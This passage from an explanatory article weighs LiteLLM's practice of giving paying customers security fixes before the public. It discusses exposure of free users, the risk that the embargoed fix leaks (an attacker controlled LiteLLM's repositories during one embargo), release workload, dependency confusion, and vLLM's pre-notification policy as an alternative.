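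The argument for giving customers fixes early is that they have time to update before attackers can find the flaw by studying the public fix. Anyone can ask an AI model to compare two versions and work out what the change repaired, so LiteLLM now assumes that attacks follow each release rather than each security advisory. In October the head start did no harm to people using the free version, because the flaw affected only servers with an enterprise licence.

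That won't be true of every flaw. If the next one also affects the free version, its users will stay exposed while paying customers update, and won't know to restrict access to their servers. LiteLLM promises to publish every fix eventually. When it announced the plan, it was still considering how to include open-source users.

The secret is also hard to keep, because an attacker can buy a licence or steal a customer's password. The attacker behind the malicious October release controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories for about half of the embargo. If the private fix was in any of them, the attacker could have read it.

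The arrangement also required LiteLLM to build, test and publish each release twice, while it was adding more fixes to older versions. Its release engineers spent most of those three weeks on the older versions, and the company called the workload unsustainable. The approval rule was relaxed in the same period, so the registry may have added to the pressure, though LiteLLM doesn't connect the two. Reaching customers was harder than building the registry, and the embargo ran a week longer than planned.

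A second server also makes dependency confusion possible, as it did for PyTorch in 2022. A customer who lets pip use both PyPI and the private server may get a newer public version that lacks the fix.

vLLM also gives some organizations early notice of vulnerabilities, but doesn't select them by payment. Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced that only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. They can prepare updates for all their users, paying or not, although people who install vLLM directly from PyPI get no head start. LiteLLM could adopt a similar rule for flaws in its free version and keep the customers-only registry for flaws that affect only customers.
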